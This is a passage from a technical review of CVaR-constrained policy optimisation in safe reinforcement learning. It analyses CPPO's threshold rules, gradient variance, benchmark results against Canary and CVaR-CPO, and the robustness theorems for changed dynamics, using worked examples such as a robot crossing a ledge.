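With the batch quantile, only episodes in the tail affect the policy. *Return Capping* instead keeps every episode but caps good returns. In terms of costs, it minimises the average of max(C, η) at a fixed η. This average equals η plus the average hinge penalty, so it is the Rockafellar–Uryasev objective.

The gain comes from how the objective is used to update the policy. For the ten episodes and η = 8, the capped costs are 8 for the eight best episodes, then 12 and 20, with a mean of 9.6. The eight good episodes are each 1.6 better than the mean, so their actions become more likely, while the other two are 2.4 and 10.4 worse. With the hinge penalty alone, the good episodes have zero weight. Return capping also spreads the capped total over the steps, so each step is assigned the change it makes to max(running cost, η).

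CPPO could get part of this benefit by subtracting the batch's mean penalty from each episode's penalty, so that the weights average zero. This would also reduce how far unclipped penalties push the new policy from the old one when PPO reuses a batch.

Choosing η is difficult because the correct cap is the value-at-risk of the optimal policy, which is rarely known before training. *Return Capping* reports significant improvements over batch-quantile methods in several environments, but some results were sensitive to the minimum value of the cap. This is plausibly because a cap below every return gives all episodes the same value, just as a threshold above every cost removes the penalty.

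Luo and Delage keep the batch quantile as the threshold and add a second learning signal. CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail, so they train a network to predict quantiles of the future return from each state and use it to improve those quantiles directly. The network learns from every step of every episode. Some trust-region methods also learn a distribution of future costs. The weight of the quantile term can shrink to zero during training, which leaves the ordinary CVaR gradient and its guarantees. It is not known whether the quantile updates converge on their own.

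They compared the methods with 20 episodes per batch and ten random seeds:

- In the maze, a shortcut led through a cell with a very noisy reward. Return capping learned high returns but did not find the safe detour with every seed, while the new method did.
- In LunarLander, landing on the right side added noise with a standard deviation of 100. Only the new method came close to always landing on the left, and it had the best CVaR.
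- In InvertedPendulum, the batch-quantile method learned slowly but avoided the noisy region well. Return capping reached high returns without avoiding it consistently, and the new method did both.

Luo and Delage designed these tasks so that the cautious choice is obvious, and they left out PPO's clipped ratios to keep the comparison fair. The ranking could therefore change under PPO. None of the methods had to meet a cost limit.

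### The rules side by side

| Rule | Threshold update | Extra cost | Guarantee | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO | One gradient step per round, scaled by λ | None | None with constant step sizes | No published check of η |
| Batch quantile (Tamar and colleagues) | Sort each batch | Sorting | Gradient bias shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N | Failed in the maze with 20 episodes per batch |
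| Separate recursion (Jiang and colleagues) | Small step after each episode, without λ | Negligible | Convergence if the policy learns more slowly | Better quantiles than baselines in investment and inventory problems |
| Single-step threshold (Lee and colleagues) | One step after each PPO update | A fresh rollout per update | Approximate convergence; exact solution only under the duality condition | η matched the quantile of speeds after training |
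| Refit to history (Chen and colleagues) | Minimise F over all past costs, with a regulariser | Storing past costs | Average F close to that of the best fixed threshold | CVaR near target, but with no policy training |
| Outer search | Fixed during each run | One run per threshold | Limit holds if F(η) ≤ ℓ exactly | No PPO test with episode costs |
| *Return Capping* | Fixed at the optimal policy's value-at-risk, if known | Tracking the running return | Correct objective if the cap is correct | Better than the batch quantile in several environments; sensitive to the minimum cap |
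| Quantile gradients (Luo and Delage) | Sort each batch | A network that predicts quantiles | Open for the quantile term | Reliable safe path in the maze; best CVaR in LunarLander |

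## Whether the cost limit holds after training

Even with a well-placed threshold, the policy has to learn from the tail to keep the CVaR under the limit. Only about εN of the N episodes in a batch receive a hinge penalty.

### Noise in the constraint gradient

The 1/(εN) rate mentioned earlier, which Tangri and Calliess credit to Tamar and colleagues, describes the *relative variance* of the CVaR gradient estimate, which is the estimate's variance divided by the squared size of the true gradient. At a relative variance of 1, the typical error is as large as the true gradient.

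The proof is short. Let X be the contribution of one episode to the gradient, which is its hinge penalty divided by ε and multiplied by ∇ log P(episode). X is zero outside the tail. Inside the tail, let m be the average of X and S the average of its squared length. Over all episodes, the average of X is εm and the average squared length is εS, so the mean of N independent episodes has variance (εS − ε²|m|²)/N. Dividing by |εm|² gives:

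relative variance = (1/(εN)) · S/|m|² − 1/N

An average of squares is never below the square of the average, so for every policy S/|m|² is at least 1 and the relative variance is at least (1 − ε)/(εN). The matching upper bound assumes that S/|m|² stays bounded as ε shrinks.

With ε = 0.02 and 20 episodes, the lower bound is 2.45, so the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 1.6 times the size of the gradient. Reducing it to a tenth of the gradient's size would take at least 4,900 episodes.

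The theorem assumes that the threshold is the true quantile and that the estimate uses no learned cost predictions. Tangri and Calliess also measured the relative variance in the grid task IcyLake for algorithms that do use such predictions. With the CVaR constraint, the relative variance still rose as ε fell.

The multiplier update uses only the value of the constraint, F − ℓ, which can be much easier to estimate than its gradient. When η is at the quantile, F − ℓ equals η − ℓ plus the mean excess over η in the tail, and only the excess depends on the sample. If costs have an upper bound, the quantile approaches that bound as ε shrinks, and the excess goes to zero. For a fixed distance between the CVaR and the limit, the relative variance of the estimated value can then fall as ε shrinks, but the relative variance of the gradient does not.

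If costs are uniform between 0 and 100, ε = 0.02, and the CVaR is 10 above the limit, then with 20 episodes the typical error in F − ℓ is about 18 percent, while the error in the gradient is at least 157 percent. The multiplier can therefore adjust correctly while the policy update is mostly noise. A learned threshold adds further error to both.

### Tail episodes per batch

Tangri and Calliess tested CPPO with ε = 0.02 on IcyLake and two simulated robot tasks, EcoAnt and PointGoal. Each batch combined 20 parallel runs of 100 steps in EcoAnt, 20 runs of 125 steps in PointGoal and 5 runs of 200 steps in IcyLake. They do not report episode lengths, so the calculation below assumes them. The shortest route across IcyLake's 4 × 4 grid takes six steps if the start and goal are in opposite corners.

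| Task | Steps per batch | Assumed episode length | Episodes per batch | Expected tail episodes | Batches with no tail episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 2,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.4 | 67% |
| EcoAnt | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 0.04 | 96% |
| PointGoal | 2,500 | 125 | 20 | 0.4 | 67% |
| IcyLake | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | 1 | 36% |
| IcyLake | 1,000 | 6 | 166 | 3.3 | 3% |

In the robot tasks, most batches would contain no tail episode even if every episode ended within one batch. Training lasted 5,000 batches in EcoAnt, 800 in PointGoal and 1,000 in IcyLake, so the noise could partly average out over many small updates.

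### Five algorithms on three tasks

In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot earns reward for running forward, and each step costs half the squared size of its motor commands. In PointGoal, a robot moves to a randomly placed target and should avoid hazardous areas. The limits on undiscounted cost were 150 in EcoAnt, 100 in PointGoal and 5.5 in IcyLake.

Besides CPPO and ordinary PPO, Tangri and Calliess tested three algorithms that limit how far each update can change the policy. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) received a cost of 1 for every episode above ℓ and had to keep the mean of that cost below 0.02, which limited the violation probability directly.

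Zhang, Leng and colleagues (2024) introduced CVaR-CPO in *CVaR-Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Unlike CPPO, it learns the whole distribution of future costs. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) describes its networks as "noncrossing", meaning that a higher quantile can never be below a lower one.

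Tangri and Calliess's Canary algorithm uses only the mean and standard deviation of the episode cost. By Cantelli's inequality, the cost exceeds ℓ in at most a fraction ε of episodes if its mean is at least √(1/ε − 1) standard deviations below ℓ, which is 7 standard deviations for ε = 0.02. Every episode with a nonzero cost helps to estimate the mean and standard deviation, so the relative variance does not grow as ε shrinks unless costs are rare.

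If costs were normally distributed, a margin of only about 2 standard deviations would be enough. But Tangri and Calliess found that a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as their trained EcoAnt policies would understate the violation probability by a factor of about two million. In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also avoid the normal assumption, by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to all costs above the mean. They also reuse episodes from earlier policies, so their estimate of an extreme quantile can draw on many more than εN episodes.

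The results below cover the second half of training and average over 30 random seeds. A seed counts as safe if its average violation probability in that period was at most 0.02.

| Task | Algorithm | Violation probability | Safe seeds | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | PPO | 0.694 | 0% | 1,321 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 0.030 | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 0.048 | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 0.038 | 0% | 123 |
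| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.002 | 100% | 81 |
| PointGoal | PPO | 0.512 | 0% | 69.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 0.060 | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 0.045 | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 0.015 | 87% | 6.4 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 0.011 | 87% | 4.0 |
| IcyLake | PPO | 0.308 | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 0.041 | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 0.354 | 0% | 1.0 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 0.020 | 53% | 0.93 |
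| IcyLake | Canary | 0.016 | 87% | 0.67 |

CPPO reduced violations by more than 90 percent compared with PPO in EcoAnt and PointGoal, but its probability of violation still ended at more than twice the permitted level. In EcoAnt it also lost more reward than any other constrained algorithm. In IcyLake it did slightly worse than PPO, which has no constraint.

CPPO's violation probability also varied a lot within each run. Tangri and Calliess divided the second half of training into 12 blocks and compared their violation probabilities, after subtracting the variation due to the limited number of episodes. The remaining standard deviation across blocks was between 0.021 and 0.027 for CPPO in all three tasks, more than the permitted probability of 0.02. For Canary it was between 0.001 and 0.007.

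### What the violation probability says about CVaR

The table does not include the CVaR, but any policy that meets the CVaR limit also meets the VaR limit, so a violation probability above ε means that the policy broke the CVaR limit. CPPO therefore broke the CVaR limit for at least part of the measured period in all 30 IcyLake seeds and in the 29 EcoAnt and 16 PointGoal seeds where it failed the safety test.

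A seed marked safe in the table may still have broken the CVaR limit. Costs in IcyLake are whole numbers, so a policy with exactly 2 percent of its episodes above 5.5 has a CVaR of at least 6. CVaR-CPO's average of 0.020 therefore shows that an algorithm can learn to avoid the tail in this task with little loss of reward, but it does not show that CVaR-CPO kept its CVaR under 5.5.

Canary's results show that policies within the CVaR limit exist in IcyLake. For any distribution, the CVaR at ε = 0.02 is at most 7 standard deviations above the mean, so a policy that satisfies Canary's constraint also satisfies the CVaR limit. In IcyLake, 22 of the 30 Canary seeds satisfied Canary's constraint on average over the second half of training. No seeds did in EcoAnt or PointGoal, although most kept the violation probability low enough.

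### How far to trust the comparison

The team that developed Canary, a competing algorithm, ran the comparison, chose the tasks, rewrote them for its own software and implemented CPPO itself. Its main measure is the violation probability, which Canary limits. This should not put CPPO at a disadvantage, because a CVaR limit is stricter than a limit on the violation probability.

Tangri and Calliess tuned only CPPO, trying 12 combinations of settings for each task. For EcoAnt and PointGoal, they combined three values of the *proportional gain* (the factor in the multiplier's proportional term) with two step sizes and two starting values for the multiplier λ, and ran each combination with two seeds. For IcyLake, they combined four gains with three step sizes and used five seeds. They ranked the combinations by how well the policies stayed within the limit, using reward only to break ties, and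 reran the leading ones with 30 seeds.

The search in EcoAnt extended to a gain of 2,400. The violation probability fell as the gain rose to 600, but it never dropped below about twice the permitted level, and training became unstable at the higher gains. In IcyLake, all 12 combinations ended with a violation probability between 0.32 and 0.37 and a reward of about 1, and neither changed even when λ reached its upper cap.

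Tangri and Calliess conclude that poor tuning does not explain CPPO's failures. The search supports this for the gain, the step size and the starting value of λ. The sweeps they describe did not vary the number of episodes per batch or the policy's learning rate, and they list no step size for the threshold among CPPO's settings. Running 200 or 2,000 episodes per batch would have tested their variance argument directly.

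### Possible causes of CPPO's failures

A shortage of tail episodes is the most plausible explanation for the EcoAnt results. CPO, CPPO and CVaR-CPO all depend on rare episodes there, and all three ended between 0.030 and 0.048. Canary learns from every episode and ended at 0.002. But Canary also keeps a much larger safety margin, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of less noise from that of more caution. Running CPPO with a stricter limit, such as 120 instead of 150, would help separate the two effects.

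Scarce data cannot fully explain CPPO's violations, since CVaR-CPO used equally large batches and had fewer violations in every task. CVaR-CPO can train its cost predictions on each step, whereas CPPO's hinge penalty assigns one number to a whole episode.

A lagging threshold would weaken the policy's incentive to avoid tail costs, but it should not let violations continue indefinitely. F is never below the true CVaR, so while the true CVaR exceeds the limit ℓ, an accurate estimate of F does too, and λ keeps rising. The lag could still do lasting damage if λ reached its cap or became so large that training broke down.

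The evidence for an unstable multiplier is better. Gao and colleagues say that proportional control is meant to reduce overshoot and oscillation. With few episodes, however, the proportional term can itself cause large swings. Suppose η equals the limit of 150 and one of 20 episodes costs 160. The batch estimate of F is then 150 + 50 · 10/20 = 175. With a gain of 600, the excess of 25 would add 15,000 to the penalty weight, unless a cap or some rescaling reduces it. A batch with no episode above 150 would add nothing. EcoAnt's reversal at high gains and the large variation in CPPO's violation probability both fit this explanation.

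IcyLake needs a different explanation, because a noisy penalty with a very large weight should at least have disturbed the policy and lowered the reward, as it did in EcoAnt. The reward in IcyLake stayed near 1 in all 12 combinations, so the penalty probably had almost no effect on the policy.

Several faults could produce this:

- If the threshold was above every cost, no episode had a penalty, but F was above the limit and λ rose to its cap. With Ying and colleagues' update rule, a larger λ would also lower the threshold faster, so this should not last unless the threshold's step size was tiny.
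- If the implementation set the threshold to the quantile of each batch, the penalty was zero in every batch of up to 50 episodes. The same code should then have had no effect in EcoAnt, where the reward fell from PPO's 1,321 to 48.
- All the algorithms capped the length of the gradient at 0.5. The cap removes most of the extra weight of 1/ε = 50 that a tail episode receives. Once the penalty dominates a batch's gradient, raising λ further has no effect.

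None of these explanations is certain, and logging the average hinge penalty in each batch would narrow them down. Without that log, the IcyLake result is better evidence of a problem in this implementation than of a general weakness in CVaR constraints for PPO. The failures in EcoAnt and PointGoal are more informative because the penalty clearly changed the policy there.

The original CPPO uses a moving limit, so it never has to keep its CVaR below a fixed number. The comparison therefore shows how its threshold formula performs under a stricter requirement.

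### A second benchmark with a simpler tail rule

Hou and colleagues also used a CPPO baseline, which stayed within the cost limit in all five of their tasks. Their version computes the quantile from each batch with ε = 0.05. Instead of using a hinge penalty, it multiplies each action's cost advantage by a weight, which is 1/ε (capped at a maximum) if the episode is in the tail and zero otherwise. The weighted advantage then enters PPO's clipped objective.

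Each algorithm trained for a million steps with five seeds. The cost is an average per step, and the limit applies to its mean. The table compares CPPO with PPO-Lagrangian, which limits the mean cost but not the tail. The limit for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is rounded.

| Task | Limit | CVaR, CPPO | CVaR, PPO-Lagrangian | Return, CPPO | Return, PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0.65 | 0.053 | 2.013 | 17.10 | 18.75 |
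| Button | 0.65 | 0.275 | 1.353 | 14.16 | 14.75 |
| Push | 0.65 | 0.284 | 1.332 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Hopper | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.099 | 607 | 3,498 |
| Ant | 3.4 | 0.067 | 0.540 | 910 | 3,943 |

On average, CPPO kept even the CVaR of its cost under the limit set for the mean. In Goal and Button, its return was only slightly lower than PPO-Lagrangian's. The paper's own algorithm, BCPPO, had a lower CVaR than CPPO in Button and Push and a higher one in the other three tasks. A PPO variant that learns quantiles of future cost also stayed under all five limits.

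This is weak evidence that a tail constraint works, even though it looks much better than the results of Tangri and Calliess. Hou and colleagues evaluated each trained policy in 20 episodes, so the worst 5 percent is a single episode and the reported CVaR is the highest cost observed. They also turned off the policies' usual randomness in these episodes, which may have prevented some of the accidents that occur during training.

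The batches were too small for CPPO to separate high-cost episodes from the rest. Each contained 1,024 steps, or 256 in some of the Button and Push runs. BCPPO's evaluation episodes in Ant, Hopper and Goal averaged about 745 steps. If CPPO's episodes were about as long, a batch held only one or two of them. When a batch holds one episode, that episode's cost is the quantile, so all its steps get the tail weight. In such batches, CPPO is close to a method that limits the mean cost, but with a much larger weight on the cost.

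The cost is artificial, combining a small penalty on the squared size of each action with a penalty of 5 or 10 whenever the robot's observation vector is longer than 15. A policy that moves little therefore incurs little cost, even if it has learned nothing about danger. In Ant, the limit was about 50 times CPPO's CVaR and more than six times PPO-Lagrangian's, so it hardly tested either algorithm.

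The low returns in Ant probably have little to do with the constraint. BCPPO's multiplier was positive in only 0.1 percent of the logged Ant updates, so it trained almost entirely as ordinary PPO, yet its return was only 1,287. CPPO used the same code as BCPPO, while PPO-Lagrangian came from a separate software library with different training settings. Some of the difference in tail costs between CPPO and PPO-Lagrangian may come from the code.

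In the benchmark, 18 of the 175 trained policies across all seven algorithms met the cost limit on average but exceeded it in their worst evaluation episode.

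## The argument that a CVaR constraint protects against changed dynamics

A policy that meets its cost limit in training may still fail after deployment, because a real robot never matches its simulator exactly. Ying and colleagues designed CPPO to reduce this risk. They consider *transition disturbance*, in which actions have different effects than in training, for example because the robot has become heavier, and *observation disturbance*, in which the policy receives a wrong description of the state. They claimed in a 2021 workshop abstract that a CVaR constraint makes policies more robust to both, and their 2022 paper supports the claim with four theorems.

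### Changed transitions and the value function range

The *value* V(s) of a state s is the expected return from s onwards under the policy. The *value function range* is the highest state value minus the lowest. An older name for it is the *span seminorm*, which *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) traces to a 1994 textbook by Puterman.

Theorem 1 also needs a measure of how much the environment has changed. For a given state and action, let P(s') be the probability of the next state s' in training and Q(s') its probability after the change. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is half the sum of |Q(s') − P(s')| over all next states. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. With δ for the largest such distance over all states and actions, and γ for the discount factor, the theorem is:

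change in expected return ≤ (2γ/(1 − γ)) · δ · range

The proof compares the old and new dynamics one step at a time. Suppose the robot takes one step under the new dynamics and the old dynamics then return. The expected return changes by γ times the sum of (Q(s') − P(s')) · V(s') over next states s'. Repeating this comparison at every later step shows that the total change is a discounted sum of these one-step changes, averaged over the states the robot visits under the new dynamics.

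Subtracting the midpoint between the highest and lowest value from every V(s') leaves each error unchanged, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The shifted values are at most half the range in absolute value. Since the sum of |Q − P| is at most 2δ, each error is at most δ times the range. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same inequality. The discount factors γ + γ² + ... add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the proof gives a bound half as large as the printed one.

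That smaller bound is the best possible in general. Suppose a robot never stumbles in training but stumbles with probability δ at each step after the change, losing 1 each time and recovering at once. Its range is 1 and its expected loss is exactly δ · γ/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a change of δ = 0.01 gives an expected loss of 0.99, which is almost the whole range.

### Disturbed observations

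Theorem 2 covers an adversary that replaces each state s with a false one. Let δ' be the largest total variation distance between the action probabilities in the true state and those the policy uses after the replacement. Then:

change in expected return ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) · δ' · range + (2/(1 − γ)) · δ' · largest reward

The proof is the same, except that the action probabilities change instead of the transitions. A wrong action also affects the immediate reward, which explains the second term.

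Unlike δ, the distance δ' depends on the policy, as Ying and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution and a disturbance shifts the mean action by 0.1. The distance is 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.99 with a standard deviation of 0.02. For a policy that always takes its mean action, δ' is 1 if a disturbance changes any action. The CVaR constraint does not directly limit this sensitivity.

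*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) addresses the sensitivity itself. Its policy makes many copies of the observed state, adds Gaussian noise to each, and takes the action with the best average predicted value across them. This makes it possible to certify bounds on the policy's performance.

### From the range to the tail of the returns

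Both bounds contain the range, so a policy with a smaller range has a better guarantee. Lowering the highest value would conflict with earning a high return, so the remaining way to reduce the range is to raise the lowest value. Ying and colleagues expect that optimising the single worst state would make the policy too cautious, so they replace the lowest value with a tail mean, the CVaR of the values over the starting states. This relaxation is reasonable because CVaR approaches the worst case as the tail fraction ε shrinks.

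An algorithm cannot compute the value of every state exactly, but it does observe the return of every episode. Theorem 3 connects the two. Let v(s) be the expected episode cost from a starting state s, so that v = −V. The theorem is then:

CVaR of v(s) over starting states ≤ CVaR of the episode cost C

The proof starts with the episodes that begin in the worst fraction ε of starting states. They make up a fraction ε of all episodes, and their mean cost is the left-hand side. The worst fraction ε of all episodes must have a mean cost at least as high. A limit on the CVaR of C therefore also limits the CVaR of v.

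The printed proof assumes that the two groups always have equal probability, which fails when there is only one starting state. The theorem is still true, and we can prove it without that assumption by using the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For any starting state, the average hinge penalty of its episodes is at least the hinge penalty of their average cost. F is therefore at least as high for C as for v at every threshold, so its minimum over thresholds is also at least as high for C.

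Theorem 4, the lower bound on return mentioned earlier, is meant to show that the constraint does not reduce return too much. If the best unconstrained policy already meets the limit, the constraint does not reduce return at all. Otherwise, that policy's worst episodes return less than β on average and its other episodes return at most M, so its expected return J is below εβ + (1 − ε)M. Any policy that meets the limit has a mean return of at least β, because the mean is never below the tail mean. Solving for β gives the earlier bound, M − (M − J)/ε.

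When α = 0.9 in the paper's notation, which means ε = 0.1, and the optimum is 90 and the maximum 100, the guaranteed return is 100 − (100 − 90)/0.1 = 0. The actual return can be nearly that low. The best policy might return 100 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, while the only policy that meets a limit slightly above 0 returns slightly more than 0 every time. Even without the theorem, a user who sets β knows that a compliant policy returns at least β on average.

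### Gaps in the chain

The range covers every state, including those the robot enters only when something goes wrong, but Theorem 3 concerns only the starting states. In the simulated robot tasks on which Ying and colleagues tested CPPO, the only randomness is a little noise added to one fixed starting state, according to the documentation of Gymnasium, a library that provides these tasks. The starting states are therefore almost identical and should have similar values. A state just before a fall can have a value thousands lower, but no episode starts there.

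With one starting state, v has a single value, the mean episode cost. Theorem 3 then reduces to the fact that the mean of a distribution is never above its CVaR, which gives no information about how values differ between states.

Even if episodes could start in any state, a limit on the tail mean would not limit the expected cost from the worst state. Suppose there are 100 equally likely starting states, 99 with an expected cost of 0 and one with 100. For ε = 0.05, the CVaR of v is 20, so a limit of 20 allows v to have a range of 100. The gap closes only as ε approaches the probability of the rarest starting state.

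The range also depends on the highest state values, which CPPO tends to raise by maximising the average return, so the range can grow even if the lowest value improves. Ying and colleagues attribute the stability of two weaker baselines to the low values of all their states. They report no measured range for any policy, so it is unknown whether CPPO reduces it.

### A walk along a ledge

An invented example shows how a policy can meet the constraint and still be fragile. A robot has to cross a mountainside in 100 steps. It can take a path along a ledge, which has no penalty, or a path over a hill, which has a penalty of 5 for energy use. Falling off the ledge has a penalty of 100 and ends the episode. In the simulator, every action works exactly as intended, and the policy always takes the same action in the same state.

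The ledge path has a cost of 0 in every episode, so its CVaR is 0 for every tail fraction. The path therefore meets any limit that some policy can meet. A strict limit makes matters worse, because a limit of 3 rules out the hill path but still allows the ledge path.

On the real mountainside, the robot has a 1 percent chance of slipping off the ledge at each step. The chance of completing all 100 steps is 0.99^100 = 0.366, so the robot falls in 63 percent of episodes. The mean cost of the ledge path rises from 0 to 63, while the cost of the hill path remains 5.

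The value function range doesn't distinguish between the paths. Under both policies, the state at the bottom of the cliff has a value of −100 and the best states have a value of 0, so the range is 100. Without discounting, the factor γ/(1 − γ) becomes the number of steps, and Theorem 1 gives an upper bound of 100 · 0.01 · 100 = 100 on each policy's loss. The bound holds for both policies, but one loses 63 and the other loses nothing. The exact formula behind the bound does distinguish them, because it includes only the states that the robot reaches under the new dynamics. Taking the maximum over all states discards this information.

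The outcome changes if slips also occur in training, even very rarely. The table uses ε = 0.02.

| Path | Mean cost in training | CVaR in training | Mean cost with 1% slips per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge, no slips in training | 0 | 0 | 63.4 |
| Ledge, 0.02% slips per step in training | 1.98 | 99.0 | 63.4 |
| Hill | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a slip probability of 0.02 percent, the robot falls in about 2 percent of training episodes. The ledge still has a lower mean cost than the hill, so a limit of 10 on the mean would allow the ledge, but a limit of 10 on the CVaR would not. In this case the CVaR constraint does protect against the change.

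The policy's own randomness can have a similar effect, since the random actions PPO uses to explore might occasionally take the agent off the ledge. This protection is unreliable, however, because a policy that learns how much to randomize its actions can satisfy the constraint by becoming more precise and staying on the ledge.

### The dual form of CVaR

The second row of the table is an instance of a general guarantee. It follows from the *dual form* of CVaR, which Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, presents as the standard bridge between risk aversion and robustness. For costs, it is:

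CVaR = max over ξ of E[ξ · C], where each episode's weight ξ lies between 0 and 1/ε and the average weight is 1

The weight ξ is the factor by which a change in the environment multiplies an episode's probability. The CVaR is therefore the highest expected cost that a change can cause without making any episode more than 1/ε times as likely.

For the earlier sample of ten episodes and ε = 0.2, the largest weight is 5, so a change can raise each episode's probability from 0.1 to at most 0.5. The worst change gives the two highest-cost episodes, with costs 12 and 20, a probability of 0.5 each. The expected cost is then 16, which equals the CVaR.

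A short calculation confirms the guarantee for any threshold η and any allowed weights:

E[ξ · C] = η + E[ξ · (C − η)] ≤ η + (1/ε) · E[max(0, C − η)] = F(η)

Therefore, if the exact F(η) is at most ℓ, the expected cost after any allowed change is at most ℓ, even when the threshold is badly placed. CPPO's moving limit doesn't rule out this bound either, because anyone can estimate F for the finished policy from a large fresh sample.

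Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, expressed the dual form as changes to the transition probabilities at each step. An adversary multiplies these probabilities by a factor at each step, and the product of the factors along any possible episode must not exceed 1/ε. They call this limit a budget, because a large change at one step leaves less room for change at the others. They prove that the worst expected cost within the budget is the CVaR, because the product of the factors is the weight ξ of the episode.

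This equality holds only if the adversary can use the whole history of the episode, as Grand-Clément's version makes explicit. An adversary that knows only the current state and time may be unable to produce the worst set of weights. This does not weaken the protection for a user, because changes such as a heavier load or a more slippery floor do not depend on what happened earlier in the episode, and the guarantee covers such changes along with those that do.

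The same guarantee applies to disturbed observations. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, actions and transitions. Disturbed observations change the action probabilities, which also multiplies the episode's probability by some factor, and the proof doesn't depend on where the factor comes from. This gives Ying and colleagues the single argument they wanted for both disturbances, and it doesn't use the value function range. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds a training method on the same dual form.

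The guarantee limits the mean cost after the change, not the CVaR. To limit the CVaR as well, training has to constrain a smaller tail. For example, if a change makes no episode more than 5 times as likely, the mean cost of the worst 10 percent of episodes after the change is at most the mean cost of the worst 2 percent before it.

### How far the budget goes

On the ledge with rare slips, the slip probability rises from 0.02 percent to 1 percent, a factor of 50. With ε = 0.02, the budget is also 50. An episode with a slip at the first step becomes 50 times as likely. The probability of an episode with a later slip rises by a smaller factor, because each step without a slip is now less likely. The change is therefore just within the budget, and the CVaR of 99 is a valid upper bound on the new mean cost of 63. If slips never occur in training, the factor is infinite and there is no guarantee.

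The budget can cover such a large change because a fall happens only once per episode. Most changes to a robot's body or surroundings affect every step. If the same factor can apply throughout an episode, each step gets only a small share of the budget:

| Steps per episode | Largest factor per step, ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.175 | 1.349 | 1.479 |
| 100 | 1.016 | 1.030 | 1.040 |
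| 1,000 | 1.0016 | 1.0030 | 1.0039 |

With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.02, a 50 percent probability at each step could rise to only 50.2 percent. Allowing a factor of 1.1 at every step would require ε to be below 10⁻⁴¹, and no training run could collect enough episodes to estimate such a tail.

Applying CVaR anew at every step, instead of once to the episode's total, avoids this problem. The adversary has a fresh budget at each step, so a tail fraction of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 per step is enough to allow a factor of 1.1 throughout. This makes the method more cautious, because the worst can now happen at every step. Grand-Clément also notes that the resulting measure can depend on when rewards arrive as well as their total. CPPO does not use this per-step version.

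If actions are normally distributed and a disturbance shifts their mean, the ratio of new to old probabilities has no upper limit, so some episodes always exceed the budget. The guarantee then needs an extra term. If those episodes have total probability q after the change, the expected cost is at most F(η) + q · (highest possible cost − η), provided that η is not above the highest possible cost. The extra term is small only if q is small. With one action variable and 1,000 steps, a constant shift of 9 percent of the standard deviation is enough to use up a budget of 50 in a typical episode.

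### A changed mass in a deterministic simulator

Ying and colleagues tested robustness to changed dynamics by altering the mass of simulated robots. In these simulators, a given state and action always lead to the same next state. With a different mass, the same motor command generally leads to a slightly different position and speed. That next state had probability 0 in training and now has probability 1, so its probability has increased by an infinite factor, and the budget does not cover the change.

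Theorem 1 does not support the argument either. Even a tiny change of mass gives a different next state, so the total variation distance is already 1. With γ = 0.99, even the sharper bound is 99 times the range, whether the mass changes by a gram or doubles. Ying and colleagues describe the gradual loss of performance with changing mass as consistent with Theorem 1, but the theorem implies no gradual relation here.

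The dual guarantee needs the cap to hold only for the distribution of episode costs, not for each sequence of states. A heavier robot could pass through entirely new states and still have a similar distribution of costs, so the CVaR measured in training would still bound its mean cost. But nobody can tell from the training data alone whether the costs will be similar, and anyone who tests the heavier robot to find out can measure its mean cost directly.

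*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with an environment that randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁ and a model that uses c₂ instead. When the resulting distributions don't overlap, their total variation distance is 1 however close they are. Their *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, is |c₁ − c₂|, so it stays small for a small change of mass.

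Asadi and colleagues prove a bound on the change in value that is proportional to this distance. The bound also depends on how quickly rewards vary between neighbouring states and how far the dynamics drive those states apart. Their theorem requires, roughly, that each step at least halves the distance between neighbouring states. When a robot is about to lose its balance, neighbouring states move apart instead, because a tiny difference decides whether it falls. The bound does not involve CVaR. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the distance to define which changed dynamics a policy should withstand.

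### Robustness outside the guarantee

A CVaR policy can still be robust to changes that no theorem covers. Chow, Tamar and colleagues tested this on a 64-by-53 grid with 80 obstacles, where each move had a 5 percent chance of going to a random neighbouring cell. On the original map, they computed one policy for a low mean cost and one for a low CVaR with ε = 0.11. They then shifted each obstacle by one cell with 50 percent probability and ran both policies 400 times on 20 such maps. The mean-cost policy failed more than 120 times, and the CVaR policy failed 5 times. The CVaR policy's successful routes cost about 4 percent more.

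The budget does not cover this test, because when a free cell becomes an obstacle, the probability of crashing there goes from zero to one. The random moves in training probably explain the result. They made it risky to pass close to an obstacle, so the CVaR policy kept its distance, which also helped when obstacles moved by one cell. The rare slips on the ledge work in the same way. Without random moves in the simulator, the CVaR policy would have had no reason to keep its distance.

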